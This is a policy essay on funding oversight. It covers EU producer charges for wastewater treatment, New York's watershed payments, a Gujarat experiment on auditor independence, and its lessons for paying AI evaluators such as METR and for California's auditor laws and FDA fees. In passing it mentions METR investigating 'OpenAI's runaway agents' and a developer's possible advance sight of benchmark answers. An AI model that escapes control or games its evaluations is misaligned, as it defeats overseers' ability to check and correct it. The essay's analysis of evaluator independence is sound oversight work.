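The European Union wrote the detailed law that Florida lacked. Its 2024 directive on urban wastewater requires larger sewage works to add a fourth stage, called quaternary treatment, to remove micropollutants. These substances, such as residues of painkillers and skin creams, do harm at very low concentrations, and many pass through ordinary treatment. Plants can remove them with activated carbon or ozone. EU countries have until 2045 to finish the work.

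Article 9 of the directive requires producers of medicines and cosmetics to pay at least 80 per cent of the full cost of building and running this stage, starting no later than the end of 2028. This is called extended producer responsibility, because a company remains responsible for its product after a customer has used it. The rule covers imports as well as goods made in the EU. Each country's producers pay through a collective organisation, which must have financial guarantees so that treatment continues if some of its members fail.

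Each producer's contribution depends on how much of each substance it sells and how hazardous that substance is in wastewater. The directive leaves the exact formula to each country. In the simplest version, if the treatment costs $K$ and producer $i$ sells a quantity $q_i$ with a hazard score of $h_i$, it pays

$$C_i = 0.8K\,\frac{q_i h_i}{\sum_j q_j h_j}.$$

Suppose the treatment costs €100 million and there are three producers. The last column shows what happens if producer B switches to an ingredient half as hazardous.

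| | Tonnes sold | Hazard score | Pays | Pays after B switches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Producer A | 100 | 1 | €20m | €26.7m |
| Producer B | 20 | 10 | €40m | €26.7m |
| Producer C | 50 | 2 | €20m | €26.7m |

B saves more than €13 million, so it has a reason to look for a safer ingredient. Britain's gambling levy charges careful and careless companies the same rate, so it offers no such reward. But the total is still €80 million, and A and C make up the difference. If all three companies halved their hazard scores at once, none of them would save anything unless the sewage works could also treat the water for less.

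Exemptions have the same effect. A producer pays nothing if it sells less than a tonne of the relevant substances a year, or can prove that those substances break down quickly or leave no micropollutants. If producer C left the original scheme because its ingredients broke down quickly, A would pay €26.7 million and B €53.3 million. So even a company that cannot qualify for an exemption has an interest in how generous the exemptions are.

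The charge on producers depends on hazard scores. In their *Joint Non-paper on the implementation of the revised Urban Waste Water Treatment Directive* (2025), Austria, Belgium, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden asked for common EU standards. They warned that countries might otherwise judge the same producers differently and that companies might relocate in response. A similar charge on AI developers would need a hazard score for each model, which would be much harder to agree on than a score for ibuprofen.

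### Are they the right polluters?

The European Commission's impact assessment attributed about 92 per cent of the micropollutants entering municipal wastewater to medicines and cosmetics, according to Bluefield Research's *EU Provisions to Reshape Wastewater Strategies for Pharma and Cosmetics* (2026). The industries dispute this. Cosmetics Europe's *Advocate General rejects targeting of pharmaceuticals and cosmetics sectors as sole funders* (2026), a press release from the industry's association, says independent studies put cosmetics at 1 to 2 per cent, not the 26 per cent the EU assumed. If the lower figure is right, cosmetics companies would be paying for pollution from other products.

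The cost estimates differ just as widely. Jessica Roswall, the EU's environment commissioner, told the European Parliament in June 2026 that removing micropollutants would cost €2.70 to €3.20 per citizen a year by 2045 (Feore, *Commission defends Urban Wastewater Directive against EPP-ECR challenge*). For about 450 million people, that is €1.2 billion to €1.4 billion a year. El Español's *Bruselas quiere obligar a la industria farmacéutica y cosmética a pagar 4.000M* (2026) put the cost at €4 billion, including €252 million for Spain. The highest estimate is €5 billion to €11 billion a year for the industry, which Jureško's *Novi trošak za pročišćavanje voda mogao bi poskupiti lijekove za milijune pacijenata* (2026) attributes to the German government. Even €11 billion would be only about €24 per person, but a small number of companies would have to pay it.

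Those companies may be unable to pass the cost on, although the OECD expected polluters to do so when it first set out the polluter-pays principle. EFPIA, the association of research-based drug companies, says its members are tied to long-term fixed prices and must absorb the charge, which could cause shortages. Shortages are most plausible for cheap generic medicines. A company that earns a cent on each tablet may stop selling them if the charge is two cents and the health service won't pay more. The directive's preamble predicts only a "marginal" effect on prices or profits across the EU, though it tells governments to watch for problems with access to medicines. If health services agree to higher prices, taxpayers will bear much of the cost of the charge, even though the EU introduced it partly to protect them.

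Either the patient or the manufacturer could be considered the polluter. The patient takes the drug, and whatever the body doesn't absorb ends up in the sewer. The manufacturer counts as a polluter under the looser definition, which covers anyone who creates the conditions for damage. Manufacturers can also change some ingredients, which patients can't, though a heart drug is much harder to replace than a perfume.

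### The legal challenges

Poland sued over the directive in March 2025. According to *The impact of Wastewater Directive on pharmaceuticals and cosmetics*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, Poland argues that the directive violates the polluter-pays principle and equal treatment by charging two industries for a problem that others also cause, and that the cost is disproportionate.

EFPIA, Cosmetics Europe and a group of generic drugmakers including Teva and Viatris asked the EU's General Court to annul the directive. The court dismissed their cases in February 2026 because they had not shown that the directive was "of direct and individual concern" to them (Taylor, *Euro Roundup*, 2026). It did not examine whether the charge was lawful. Several drug companies appealed in May (Clifford Chance, *ECJ Proceedings*, 2026). Irish drug industry associations instead brought a challenge in Ireland's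 High Court, which has asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the directive is valid (DLA Piper, *Legal challenge to the UWWTD's new extended producer responsibility regime*, 2026).

The European Parliament passed a resolution in June calling for a reassessment. Roswall refused to delay the directive. Greens/EFA's *Right-wing muddying the waters at expense of local communities* (2026) argued that weakening the rules would shift the cost to towns.

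On 3 September 2026, in Poland's case, Juliane Kokott, an advocate general who advises the Court of Justice, recommended annulling the 80 per cent rule and the list of products it covers. According to EFPIA, which welcomed her opinion, she found serious flaws in the calculation of how toxic the two industries' residues were, doubtful data on some medicines, and too little attention to other sources of micropollutants. Rzeczpospolita's *Rzecznik TSUE przyłącza się do zastrzeżeń Polski w sprawie dyrektywy ściekowej* (2026), an independent news report, confirms the recommendation and says she doubted that the charge was proportionate. Her criticism concerns the evidence for choosing these two industries, so it would not prevent the EU from charging polluters on the basis of a better calculation.

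The opinion does not bind the court, which should give its judgment in 2027, according to Redacción Médica's *Europa activa salvaguardas a medicamentos ante la Directiva de Aguas* (2026). The Commission maintains that its cost assessment is "robust". On 25 November it opened a consultation on which products to exempt, according to Redacción Médica's *Bruselas abre la consulta para fijar la exención de la industria farmacéutica* (2026). It has until the end of 2027 to adopt the detailed criteria, a year before producers have to start paying.

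If the court follows the advocate general, sewage works will still have to add the fourth stage, because she did not propose annulling that requirement. Water customers and taxpayers would have to pay for it until the EU agreed on a new charge.

### New York pays upstream

New York City gets more than 90 per cent of its water from reservoirs in the Catskill and Delaware watersheds, a region of forests, dairy farms and small towns north-west of the city. Federal rules require cities to filter water from rivers and lakes unless they can show that it is already clean enough. Forest Trends' *Ecosystem Services in the New York City Watershed* reports that in the 1990s the city could either build a filtration plant, which would have cost $8 billion to $10 billion, including about $6 billion for construction, or protect the land around the reservoirs for an estimated $1.5 billion.

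The city chose to protect the land, and in January 1997 it signed an agreement with the upstate communities, New York State, EPA and several environmental groups. In return, EPA let it supply unfiltered water. The city had to offer to buy land from the owners of 355,000 acres, more than a third of the million acres west of the Hudson River that supply it, according to UC Davis' *New York City*. The *New York City Watershed Memorandum of Agreement* (1997) limited the city's power to force owners to sell and committed it to paying willing sellers a fair market price. These terms mattered locally because the city had seized valleys and flooded villages to build the reservoirs.

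By about 2020 the city had spent some $2.5 billion, according to SEJ's *After Decades Landmark NYC Watershed Protection Plan Working*. The money upgraded 42 sewage works, replaced leaking septic tanks, stabilised stream banks, kept land free from development and helped farmers keep manure out of streams. The Watershed Agricultural Council's *Who We Are* says that by 2018 more than $255 million had gone to farm and forest projects and 290 farms west of the Hudson, covering 153,000 acres, had joined the farm programme. Local farmers run the council, which probably helped their neighbours trust it.

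The total comes to about $109 million a year, or a little over $11 for each of the 9.5 million customers. *How 300 farmers are saving New York City billions*, published by EDF, an environmental group that promotes such schemes, puts the cost of just maintaining a filtration system at about $100 million a year. So the city protected the land for roughly what it would have spent on maintaining a filtration plant, and avoided the cost of building one.

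Cost estimates for unbuilt plants deserve some suspicion, especially when they come from people defending the decision not to build. The city's Independent Budget Office (IBO), which has less reason to exaggerate, put the construction cost at $6 billion to $10 billion. The filtration plant the city built for its much smaller Croton system cost more than $3 billion. Even if the large plant had cost half the lowest estimate, the deal would still look reasonable once running costs are included.

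Later spending may be worse value. Circle of Blue's *After More Than Two Decades Landmark New York City Watershed Protection Plan* reports that an expert panel thought the early investments had already produced most of their benefits and advised the city to rebalance its spending on land. The panel's report, the National Academies' *Review of the New York City Watershed Protection Program* (2020), notes that some parts of the programme are voluntary and others mandatory, so the city didn't rely only on paying people.

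The deal was possible because there was one large, identifiable beneficiary. Nine million people could not have negotiated separately with hundreds of farmers, and each would have had reason to let the others pay. But they all buy their water from one city system, which spreads the cost across their bills. The city was like Olson's largest member, who gains enough to pay for everything alone. It also knew what failure would cost, because federal law would have made it build the plant. Without that requirement, the city might well have put off the decision.

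### What each way of paying requires

Taxpayer grants need the least information. The federal government didn't have to know whose sewage had done the damage or who enjoyed the cleaner river, so building could start quickly. Grants suit problems with too many polluters and beneficiaries to charge, but someone still has to check that each project is worth its cost.

Charging polluters requires a convincing measure of each one's share of the pollution and a law that sets who pays, how much and to whom. Florida could measure the phosphorus but never passed the law, while Europe passed the law before it had a measure that would survive a legal challenge. The liability system for toxic waste sites avoids some of these problems by settling shares after the damage is done, but this leads to long arguments between lawyers.

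Beneficiaries will pay if they can act together, expect to lose more by refusing, and can tell whom to pay and whether the payment worked. New York City can check its results by testing the water in its reservoirs. The people at risk from a dangerous AI model have no single buyer like the city's water system, but banks or hospitals could form a joint buyer for the particular harms they face.

### Is it wrong to pay people not to pollute?

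A farmer whose cattle foul a stream harms the people who drink from it. When the city buys him a fence or a concrete pad for storing manure, it seems to reward him for causing the problem, while a neighbour who already paid for his own fence gets nothing. Payment could also lead farmers to put off improvements until the city offers to fund them, and somebody could even threaten to pollute in order to be paid not to.

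The usual reply is that the objection assumes the city was entitled to pure water from other people's land. Farms were operating in the Catskills long before the city built reservoirs there, and most of the farmers were not breaking any law. The city wanted them to do more than the law required, so it paid them to do it. Coase would add that it matters which side can solve the problem more cheaply.

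There are also practical reasons to share the cost with farmers. EDF (2017) describes the interests of the farmers and the city as aligned, because the projects improve the farms as well as the water. If farmers had to pay the full cost, some might sell their land, and houses with septic tanks and paved roads could replace their fields. A contribution towards a manure pad also leaves little profit for someone who only pretends to be a threat.

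These replies work much less well for a business that can create new threats at will. Unlike a dairy farmer, who can't easily find another stream to pollute, an AI developer that received public money for holding back a dangerous model could train another one and ask to be paid again.

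## Who pays the auditor: pollution audits in Gujarat and the testing of AI models

Charging polluters requires trustworthy measurements of their pollution, but in many places the polluter hires the auditor who takes them. Companies also hire the firms that audit their accounts and rate their credit. An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to go easy on the client. In the Indian state of Gujarat, four economists and the state's environmental regulator tested what happens when someone else chooses and pays the auditor. Organisations that test AI models face the same conflict of interest, and they also can't test an unreleased model unless its developer lets them.

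### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat has about 5 per cent of India's people and produces 19 per cent of the country's registered manufacturing output. Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme has required plants likely to pollute heavily to submit an environmental audit every year. At the time of the experiment, all but the most polluting of these plants hired a private auditor. The auditor was supposed to visit in three different seasons, sample the wastewater and chimney gases, and send the results to the plant and to the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

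On paper the scheme had serious safeguards. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and they could lose their certificates for a false report. A plant that submitted no audit risked losing its water and electricity.

Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid an average of about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly $800 to carry out. The cheapest reports sold for $200 to $300. These prices may explain why the audits were unreliable, since some auditors were presumably not taking all the samples for that little money.

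### What the experiment changed

The experiment covered all 473 plants that needed a private audit in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. Most were textile factories. Of the 473 plants, 233 were randomly assigned to a new system and 240 stayed under the old one. The new system applied to the audits for 2009 and 2010 and had four parts.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
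- The auditor received a flat fee of $900 from a central pool, enough to cover an honest audit and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges returned unannounced and repeated 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the spot-checks earned $1,050 per audit, the next quarter $800 and the least accurate quarter $700, so the average stayed at $900.

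The experiment shows what happens when a plant stops paying its auditor directly. It did not test a levy on the plants, because the money in the pool was raised for the study.

Near the end of the second year, the same colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare what auditors had reported with what was coming out of the chimneys under both systems.

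### Fewer false reports

The legal limit for dust in chimney gas was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7 per cent of plants exceeded it, but the spot-checks found that 59 per cent did. Most of the auditors' readings were slightly below the limit, low enough for a plant to pass but not so low as to look suspicious. The table gives the share of dust readings between 75 and 100 per cent of the limit.

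| | Auditors' reports | Spot-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Plant chose and paid the auditor | 73% | 19% |
| Auditor assigned and paid from the pool | 39% | 14% |

The spot-checks didn't show the same bunching below the limit, which rules out the innocent explanation that plants cleaned up only as much as the law required.

Across all pollutants, 29 per cent of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system cut that share by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once (9 in the first year and 15 in the second). The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit when the researchers had assigned it to the plant, so better auditors don't explain the change.

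### Less pollution from the worst plants

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system. Nearly all the reduction was in wastewater pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

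This pattern fits how the pollution board punished offenders. The board threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where its inspectors found pollution just over the limit, but in over 70 per cent of cases where they found more than ten times the limit. Only the worst polluters therefore had much to fear from an honest audit.

The evidence that the reform cut pollution is weaker than the evidence that it made auditors more honest. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the difference in pollution, and capping the top 1 per cent of readings roughly halves that difference, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings are real, because those plants had a history of violations and other samples from them also showed high pollution.

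They also tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 extra per plant and produced benefits worth $7,300. The cost figure leaves out part of what plants spent on cutting pollution, and the value placed on cleaner air and water is uncertain, so the estimate shows at most that the reform was probably worthwhile.

### What the experiment can't separate

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because the sample was too small to test each one separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether random assignment would work without spot-checks, or how much the higher fee mattered.

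Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Without spot-checks, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. If plants chose their own auditors, an auditor could still win business by being known as lenient. And if the fee didn't cover the cost of sampling, even an auditor with no wish to please the plant would have a reason to invent the numbers.

The accuracy bonus started a year later than the other changes, which provides some separate evidence of its effect. At the start of the second year, the pollution that assigned auditors reported jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations compared with the old system. The researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

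The bonus was probably not enough by itself. Honest work cost an auditor about $520 more per audit than the usual practice. Moving from the least accurate group to the most accurate raised the fee by $350. If $D$ is what an auditor expected to lose in other ways by being caught, honesty paid only if

$$350 + D \geq 520,$$

so $D$ had to be at least $170 per audit. In the first year there was no bonus, and $D$ had to cover the whole $520. These are averages, and honest work cost some auditors less. But the calculation suggests that many of them feared losing future work or their certificates, and that fear depends on having a regulator who can take both away.

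In 2015 the pollution board adopted random assignment of auditors across the state. It is less clear how consistently the board has kept up the spot-checks and paid auditors for accuracy, or whether auditors have kept reporting honestly. Duflo and colleagues had warned that the effect might fade, for example if the spot-checkers started colluding with the auditors.

### METR refuses money but accepts access

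METR, the nonprofit that helped investigate OpenAI's runaway agents, has gone further than most auditors to avoid being paid by the companies it assesses. It has accepted no funding from AI companies and relies mainly on donations from foundations, individuals and pooled funds. The British government's AI Security Institute also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract to give technical help to the European Union's AI Office.

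According to its *Why donate?*, METR also refuses donations made by frontier company employees or at their direction. In an earlier fundraising appeal, *FYI*, it was open to gifts from employees as long as they weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. The ban makes sense because many employees own shares in their company, and a damaging evaluation could reduce their value.

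Some money made from AI may still reach METR indirectly. METR's supporters include donors advised by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose backer, Jaan Tallinn, was an early investor in Anthropic. This is a much weaker tie than a fee, since Anthropic can't cut off Tallinn's money if it dislikes a report.

Refusing company money makes it harder for METR to hire. It competes for researchers with AI developers, which have raised pay very quickly, and it has said that fundraising limits how many people it can hire.

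METR's policy makes an exception for free use of the developers' models, which METR describes as significant and uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. *California is deciding who may verify AI* (Stan, 2026) points out that the Hugging Face investigation used free credits of this kind. METR listed free access among its "conflicting incentives" in the earlier appeal.

This free access has two parts that need different remedies. The first is credits for models already on sale, which METR could buy if donors or a government gave it enough money. The second is access to unreleased models and developers' internal records, which no outsider can buy without the developer's agreement. To keep that access, METR also has to keep what it learns confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of secrecy, which cover its relationships with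 developers and its funding as well as the models.

METR has solved the fee problem that the Gujarat reform addressed, but not the selection problem, because a developer can still decide whether to invite METR back. Unlike in Gujarat, no second organisation routinely repeats a fifth of the tests.

### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

In November 2024 Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems. Epoch kept most of them secret so that developers couldn't train their models on the answers. The best models at the time solved under 2 per cent. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved about 25 per cent. The same day, Epoch publicly acknowledged OpenAI's support for the first time, in a revised version of the FrontierMath paper.

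OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems, owned them, and could see the solutions to most of them. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch's associate director, explained on the forum LessWrong in January 2025 that the contract had prevented Epoch from disclosing OpenAI's role until around the time of the o3 announcement. He accepted that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell the mathematicians who wrote the problems, some of whom had not known. OpenAI had made only a verbal agreement not to train its models on the problems.

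No evidence has emerged that OpenAI broke this promise. When Epoch tested the publicly released o3 in April 2025, the model scored about 10 per cent, compared with 25 per cent in OpenAI's own test in December. The two scores are not directly comparable, because the released model differed from the one OpenAI had tested, OpenAI had probably let its model use more computing power, and the set of problems had changed. Models have improved so much since then that neither score matters much now.

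The arrangement still matters because the company being tested paid for the test and could see most of the answers. In Gujarat, plants under both systems knew the date of the auditor's visit and could run their filters properly that day, but a developer with the solutions to a test can prepare far more thoroughly.

Epoch kept back the solutions to about 50 problems so that it could check for this. This form of spot-check was a sensible precaution, but readers in December didn't know they had any reason to ask for one. Disclosure is an easy remedy. It would have let mathematicians decide whether to contribute and outsiders decide how far to trust the result, without changing the benchmark or OpenAI's score.

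### California's two laws

On 9 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors. SB 813 requires California's Government Operations Agency to set criteria for designating expert auditors (independent verification organisations). AB 1405 creates a compulsory register of AI auditors. The details below come from the signed texts, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) and CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026).

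| | SB 813 | AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays the auditor | The company under assessment may pay, at reasonable market rates | The client may pay "reasonable compensation" |
| Who chooses the auditor | The company, which doesn't have to hire one | The client |
| Main conflicts covered | Pay that depends on the result; control by the company under assessment | Financial or business ties; auditing one's own work; job talks with the client during the audit; using staff who worked on the subject for the client in the past 12 months |
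| When it starts | The agency must set its criteria by 1 January 2028 | Auditors must register from 1 January 2029 |

Neither law assigns auditors to companies or sets up a pool to pay them. One charges registered auditors an annual fee towards the cost of running the register. The other, SB 813, has no fee, so the state will presumably pay for the agency's work under it.

Senator Jerry McNerney's office, which wrote SB 813, calls it a voluntary framework. Under the law, nobody has to hire a verification organisation or undergo an audit to develop or use AI in California. AB 1405 doesn't require audits either. It regulates only audits that check whether a company's internal controls meet state law, so a test of whether a model could help design a weapon may well fall outside it.

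The rules on conflicts of interest are reasonable, but they mostly deal with obvious corruption. SB 813 rules out paying an auditor more for a favourable result. Gujarat's auditors had a reason to report favourably even without such a bonus, because they knew that a plant with a bad report would hire somebody else next time. A flat fee creates the same pressure if the client can withdraw next year's work. Gujarat at least made plants change auditors after three years, but California sets no such limit.

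AB 1405's limits on auditors taking jobs with their clients also became weaker as the bill moved through the legislature. An earlier draft banned auditors from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans individual auditors from seeking or negotiating one only while they are working on the audit. Accountants who follow their own profession's rules are exempt from the law's separate independence standards.

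The biggest difference from Gujarat is that AB 1405 requires the auditor to give the report to the client, but doesn't require anyone to publish it or send it to the state. Gujarat's auditors had to send their reports to the regulator, and the dirtiest plants cleaned up because the regulator might act on them. AB 1405 does usefully require the report to describe any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received. The agency can investigate complaints and remove an auditor from the register, but it has no programme of surprise checks.

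Illinois has gone further on both demand and disclosure, although developers still hire their own auditors. In July it enacted a law that requires annual outside audits of large frontier developers, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). According to *SB 813* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the law as the legislature passed it applies to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, requires them to publish audit summaries, and lets the Illinois attorney general read the full reports.

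### The software industry's objection

The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both California laws. It said in August that they "put the cart before the horse" by regulating AI audits while standards were still developing (Business Software Alliance's *BSA Calls for Workable, Risk-Based AI Rules in California* (2026)).

The Business Software Alliance (2026) set out its case against SB 813 in a letter to McNerney. It argued that California should first decide which uses of AI need an outside audit and what the audit should examine. It wanted the state to rely on international standards, and complained that SB 813 doesn't require a verification organisation to have minimum experience or a record of successful audits. It preferred that companies run risk management programmes and assess the impact of their own systems, rather than be audited.

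Under SB 813, if somebody sues over harm from an AI system, a court can consider an audit done to a recognised standard, although the audit doesn't settle the case. The association fears that companies will feel obliged to buy audits as a defence, which would make a voluntary scheme compulsory in practice.

That fear is plausible, and it points to a problem the letter doesn't mention. A company that buys an audit to show a judge has a strong reason to look for a lenient auditor. The original version of SB 813 would have made this problem much worse. According to *SB 813*, the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of that draft, the bill offered developers of certified models immunity from some injury claims, and its sponsor, Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers.

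The association is right that the qualifications are vague. Its alternative, letting companies assess their own products, is weaker because outsiders have little reason to trust those assessments. The association also doesn't speak for all its members on this. It lists OpenAI as a member, but OpenAI supported both laws, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

### Four ways to pay an AI evaluator

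*The client pays.* This is the simplest method, and it puts the cost on the developer, as the polluter-pays principle requires. It also lets the developer shop around for a lenient auditor, which was the problem in Gujarat. A market with few auditors may reduce this problem, because a well-known auditor has more to lose from a scandal. Duflo and colleagues accept this point but note that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States have not kept reporting reliable without oversight.

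*Developers pay into a pool, and somebody else assigns the evaluator.* This option is closest to the Gujarat reform, except that a levy replaces the research funds. In June 2026, Anthropic similarly called for government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer. The cost would be manageable. Suppose five developers each release four models a year, a full evaluation costs $1 million, and a second team repeats a fifth of the work. The total is $24 million a year, or $4.8 million per developer. Even if the real cost were ten times higher, it would be small next to Anthropic's quarterly revenue.

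*Taxpayers pay.* Government evaluators such as Britain's AI Security Institute don't need fees from developers, and a legislature can give them powers that no private evaluator has. But developers get their testing for free and the evaluator is exposed to political change, as is already the case with Britain's institute.

*Donors pay.* Donations let METR refuse company money, but they may not grow as fast as the need for testing. Donors also can't require a developer to give testers access.

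A pool with assignment looks best for routine tests that every frontier model should undergo, because developers still pay but can't choose their testers. Donations suit work that no official body has thought of yet, and governments are better placed to test for dangers that involve secret information, such as weapons.

### How far the Gujarat result reaches

The same auditors behaved differently depending on who hired them and who checked their work, and this is the finding that best applies to AI testing. Even an honest AI evaluator can respond to similar pressure. Testing a model involves many judgements, such as how hard to probe it and how to describe an ambiguous result, and an evaluator who hopes to be invited back may tilt each one slightly in the developer's favour.

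Random assignment would help less in a market with few evaluators. Gujarat had 34 to 42 audit firms in each year of the experiment. If only four organisations can evaluate a frontier model and one of them is lenient, the lenient one would still get a quarter of the work. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client takes a lot of work. That seems sensible for AI, because an evaluator needs time to learn how a developer's systems work.

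Spot-checks are also harder for AI models. If two engineers with the same equipment get very different readings from the same chimney, one of them is probably wrong. Two competent teams testing a model, however, can disagree about what it can do because one found a better way of prompting it. A pool could pay for repeat tests, but paying evaluators by how closely their results match might discourage them from looking for dangers that other teams would miss.

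Access is the hardest problem, because the developer controls it even if somebody else chooses the evaluator and pays them from a pooled fund. A plant in Gujarat could clean up before a visit, but it couldn't substitute a different chimney for the auditor to test. An AI developer can give an evaluator a version of the model with extra safeguards, withhold the training records, or allow two days for work that needs two months.

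So an AI version of the reform would need a fifth part, a legal right of access. Illinois gives its auditors a right to see the materials they need to check compliance. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to demand access to general-purpose models and appoint independent experts to evaluate them. Stan reports that Europe appointed 60 independent experts in June. A weaker substitute would be to make evaluators publish what they asked for and what the developer refused. AB 1405 already makes auditors record gaps in their access, so California would only need to require that part of the report to be public.

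## Fees that pay for the regulator: drug review and New York's AI law

Honest audits reduced pollution in Gujarat because a regulator could act on them, and somebody has to pay a regulator's staff. Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine can go on sale. In return, the agency aims to finish most reviews by a deadline. From January 2027, New York State will charge the largest AI developers to fund an office that oversees them. The drug fees have existed for much longer, and there has been a dispute over whether the deadlines made medicines less safe.

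### How the drug fees work

Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act, a company pays a fee when it applies to sell a drug and then an annual fee for each approved product. For the year that began in October 2026, the application fee is $4,600,753 if clinical data are required and half that if they aren't. The annual fee is $416,857 per product, according to *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates* by RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

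The agency works backwards from a total. It takes the previous year's base revenue and adjusts it for inflation, workload, hiring and reserves, following rules set by Congress. Applications must supply a fifth of the resulting target and annual product fees the other four-fifths. If the target is $R$, and the agency expects $A$ paying applications and $P$ paying products, the fees are

$$\text{application fee}=\frac{0.2R}{A},\qquad \text{product fee}=\frac{0.8R}{P}.$$

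With a target of $1.5 billion, 65 applications and 2,900 products, these come to about $4.6 million and $414,000, close to the real fees.

The agency therefore collects roughly the same total whether or not it approves a particular drug. A company pays when it applies, so the agency keeps that fee even if it rejects the drug, and an extra approval mostly divides the same revenue target among more products. A factory in Gujarat could switch to a more lenient auditor, but a drug company that wants to sell in the United States needs this agency's approval.

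The FDA spent $1.36 billion of fee money and $399 million of taxpayers' money on drug review in the year to September 2025, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Fees covered 77 per cent of the cost. The agency collected more than four times as much in fees that year as in the programme's first five years combined, before adjusting for inflation. Exceptions for rare-disease drugs, and waivers mainly for small companies, exempted 43 per cent of applications from fees that year, counting a half-fee application as half, and the companies that do pay make up the difference.

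### A new deal every five years

Congress has to renew the fees every five years. Before each renewal, the agency negotiates with the drug industry over the fees and performance goals, such as how quickly it will review applications. It also has to consult patients, consumer groups, doctors and scientists, but they are not parties to the deal. Congress makes the final decision, as the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) explains.

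The current programme expires in September 2027. Without a new law, the FDA "will no longer be able to collect user fees" for later years (FDA, 2025). It would lose more than three-quarters of its drug review budget, so neither the agency nor Congress can easily let the programme lapse.

The FDA published the proposed terms for 2028 to 2032 in August 2026. They keep the existing goals for reviewing new drugs, according to RAPS's *PDUFA VIII FDA outlines goals program enhancements in commitment letter*. They also add meetings where companies can resolve factory problems before they delay an approval. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026) explains that a company would pay half the application fee if it submitted data from at least one new early-stage trial in the United States. That discount needs separate legislation.

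The industry does not get everything it asks for. It wanted the discount to come with faster handling of requests to begin human trials, but the agency refused to negotiate on this, according to American Action Forum's *PDUFA VIII*, a commentary from a centre-right think tank. At a meeting in April, patient and consumer groups worried that promises of efficiency could overshadow safety. People who raised concerns in September were commenting on a finished draft, which officials and industry representatives presented together, as the agenda for the FDA's *Public Meeting on the Recommendations for Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)* (2026) shows.

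### Faster reviews

In 1992 the FDA took more than 29 months on average to review an application. The median approval time is now 12 months for a standard drug and 8 months for a priority one, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). In 1992, 70 per cent of new medicines reached patients in another country first, whereas about 70 per cent are now approved first in the United States. The Chamber is a business lobby, and it compares an average with a median, which exaggerates the change if a few very slow reviews pulled up the old average. But such a large fall in review times is hard to dismiss, and the fees paid for many more reviewers. Drug review staffing rose from 4,461 full-time equivalents in 2021 to 5,153 in 2025.

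In a 2008 cost-benefit analysis, the economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner under the fee programme had saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. They put the loss from drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons at 56,000 years at most.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

Also in 2008, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn published a study of the deadlines in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found that after the fee programme started, approvals began to bunch in the weeks just before a deadline. They then compared how many drugs approved in the two months before their deadline later had problems with how many did among drugs approved at any other time.

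| What happened after approval | Odds for just-before-deadline drugs, relative to others | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 times | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New "black box" warning, the most serious kind | 4.4 times | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker stopped selling at least one form of the drug | 3.3 times | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The intervals are wide because serious problems are rare. Only 21 drugs had been withdrawn or received a black box warning since 1993, and the FDA had approved 14 of them in the two months before the deadline, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. Moving two or three drugs from one group to the other would change the result considerably.

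Clark Nardinelli and other FDA officials focused on this weakness in their reply to the journal. They wrote that the study's data contained errors, and that they could not reproduce a statistically significant link after correcting them. Carpenter's team stood by the main finding.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, studied the question again with more years of data and more measures of safety problems, including safety alerts and major label changes. They again found that approvals clustered before deadlines and that these drugs had more safety problems. Records of the agency's outside advisory committees suggested that this may be because reviewers settle whether a drug works and then run short of time to decide what the label should warn about and how to manage the risks.

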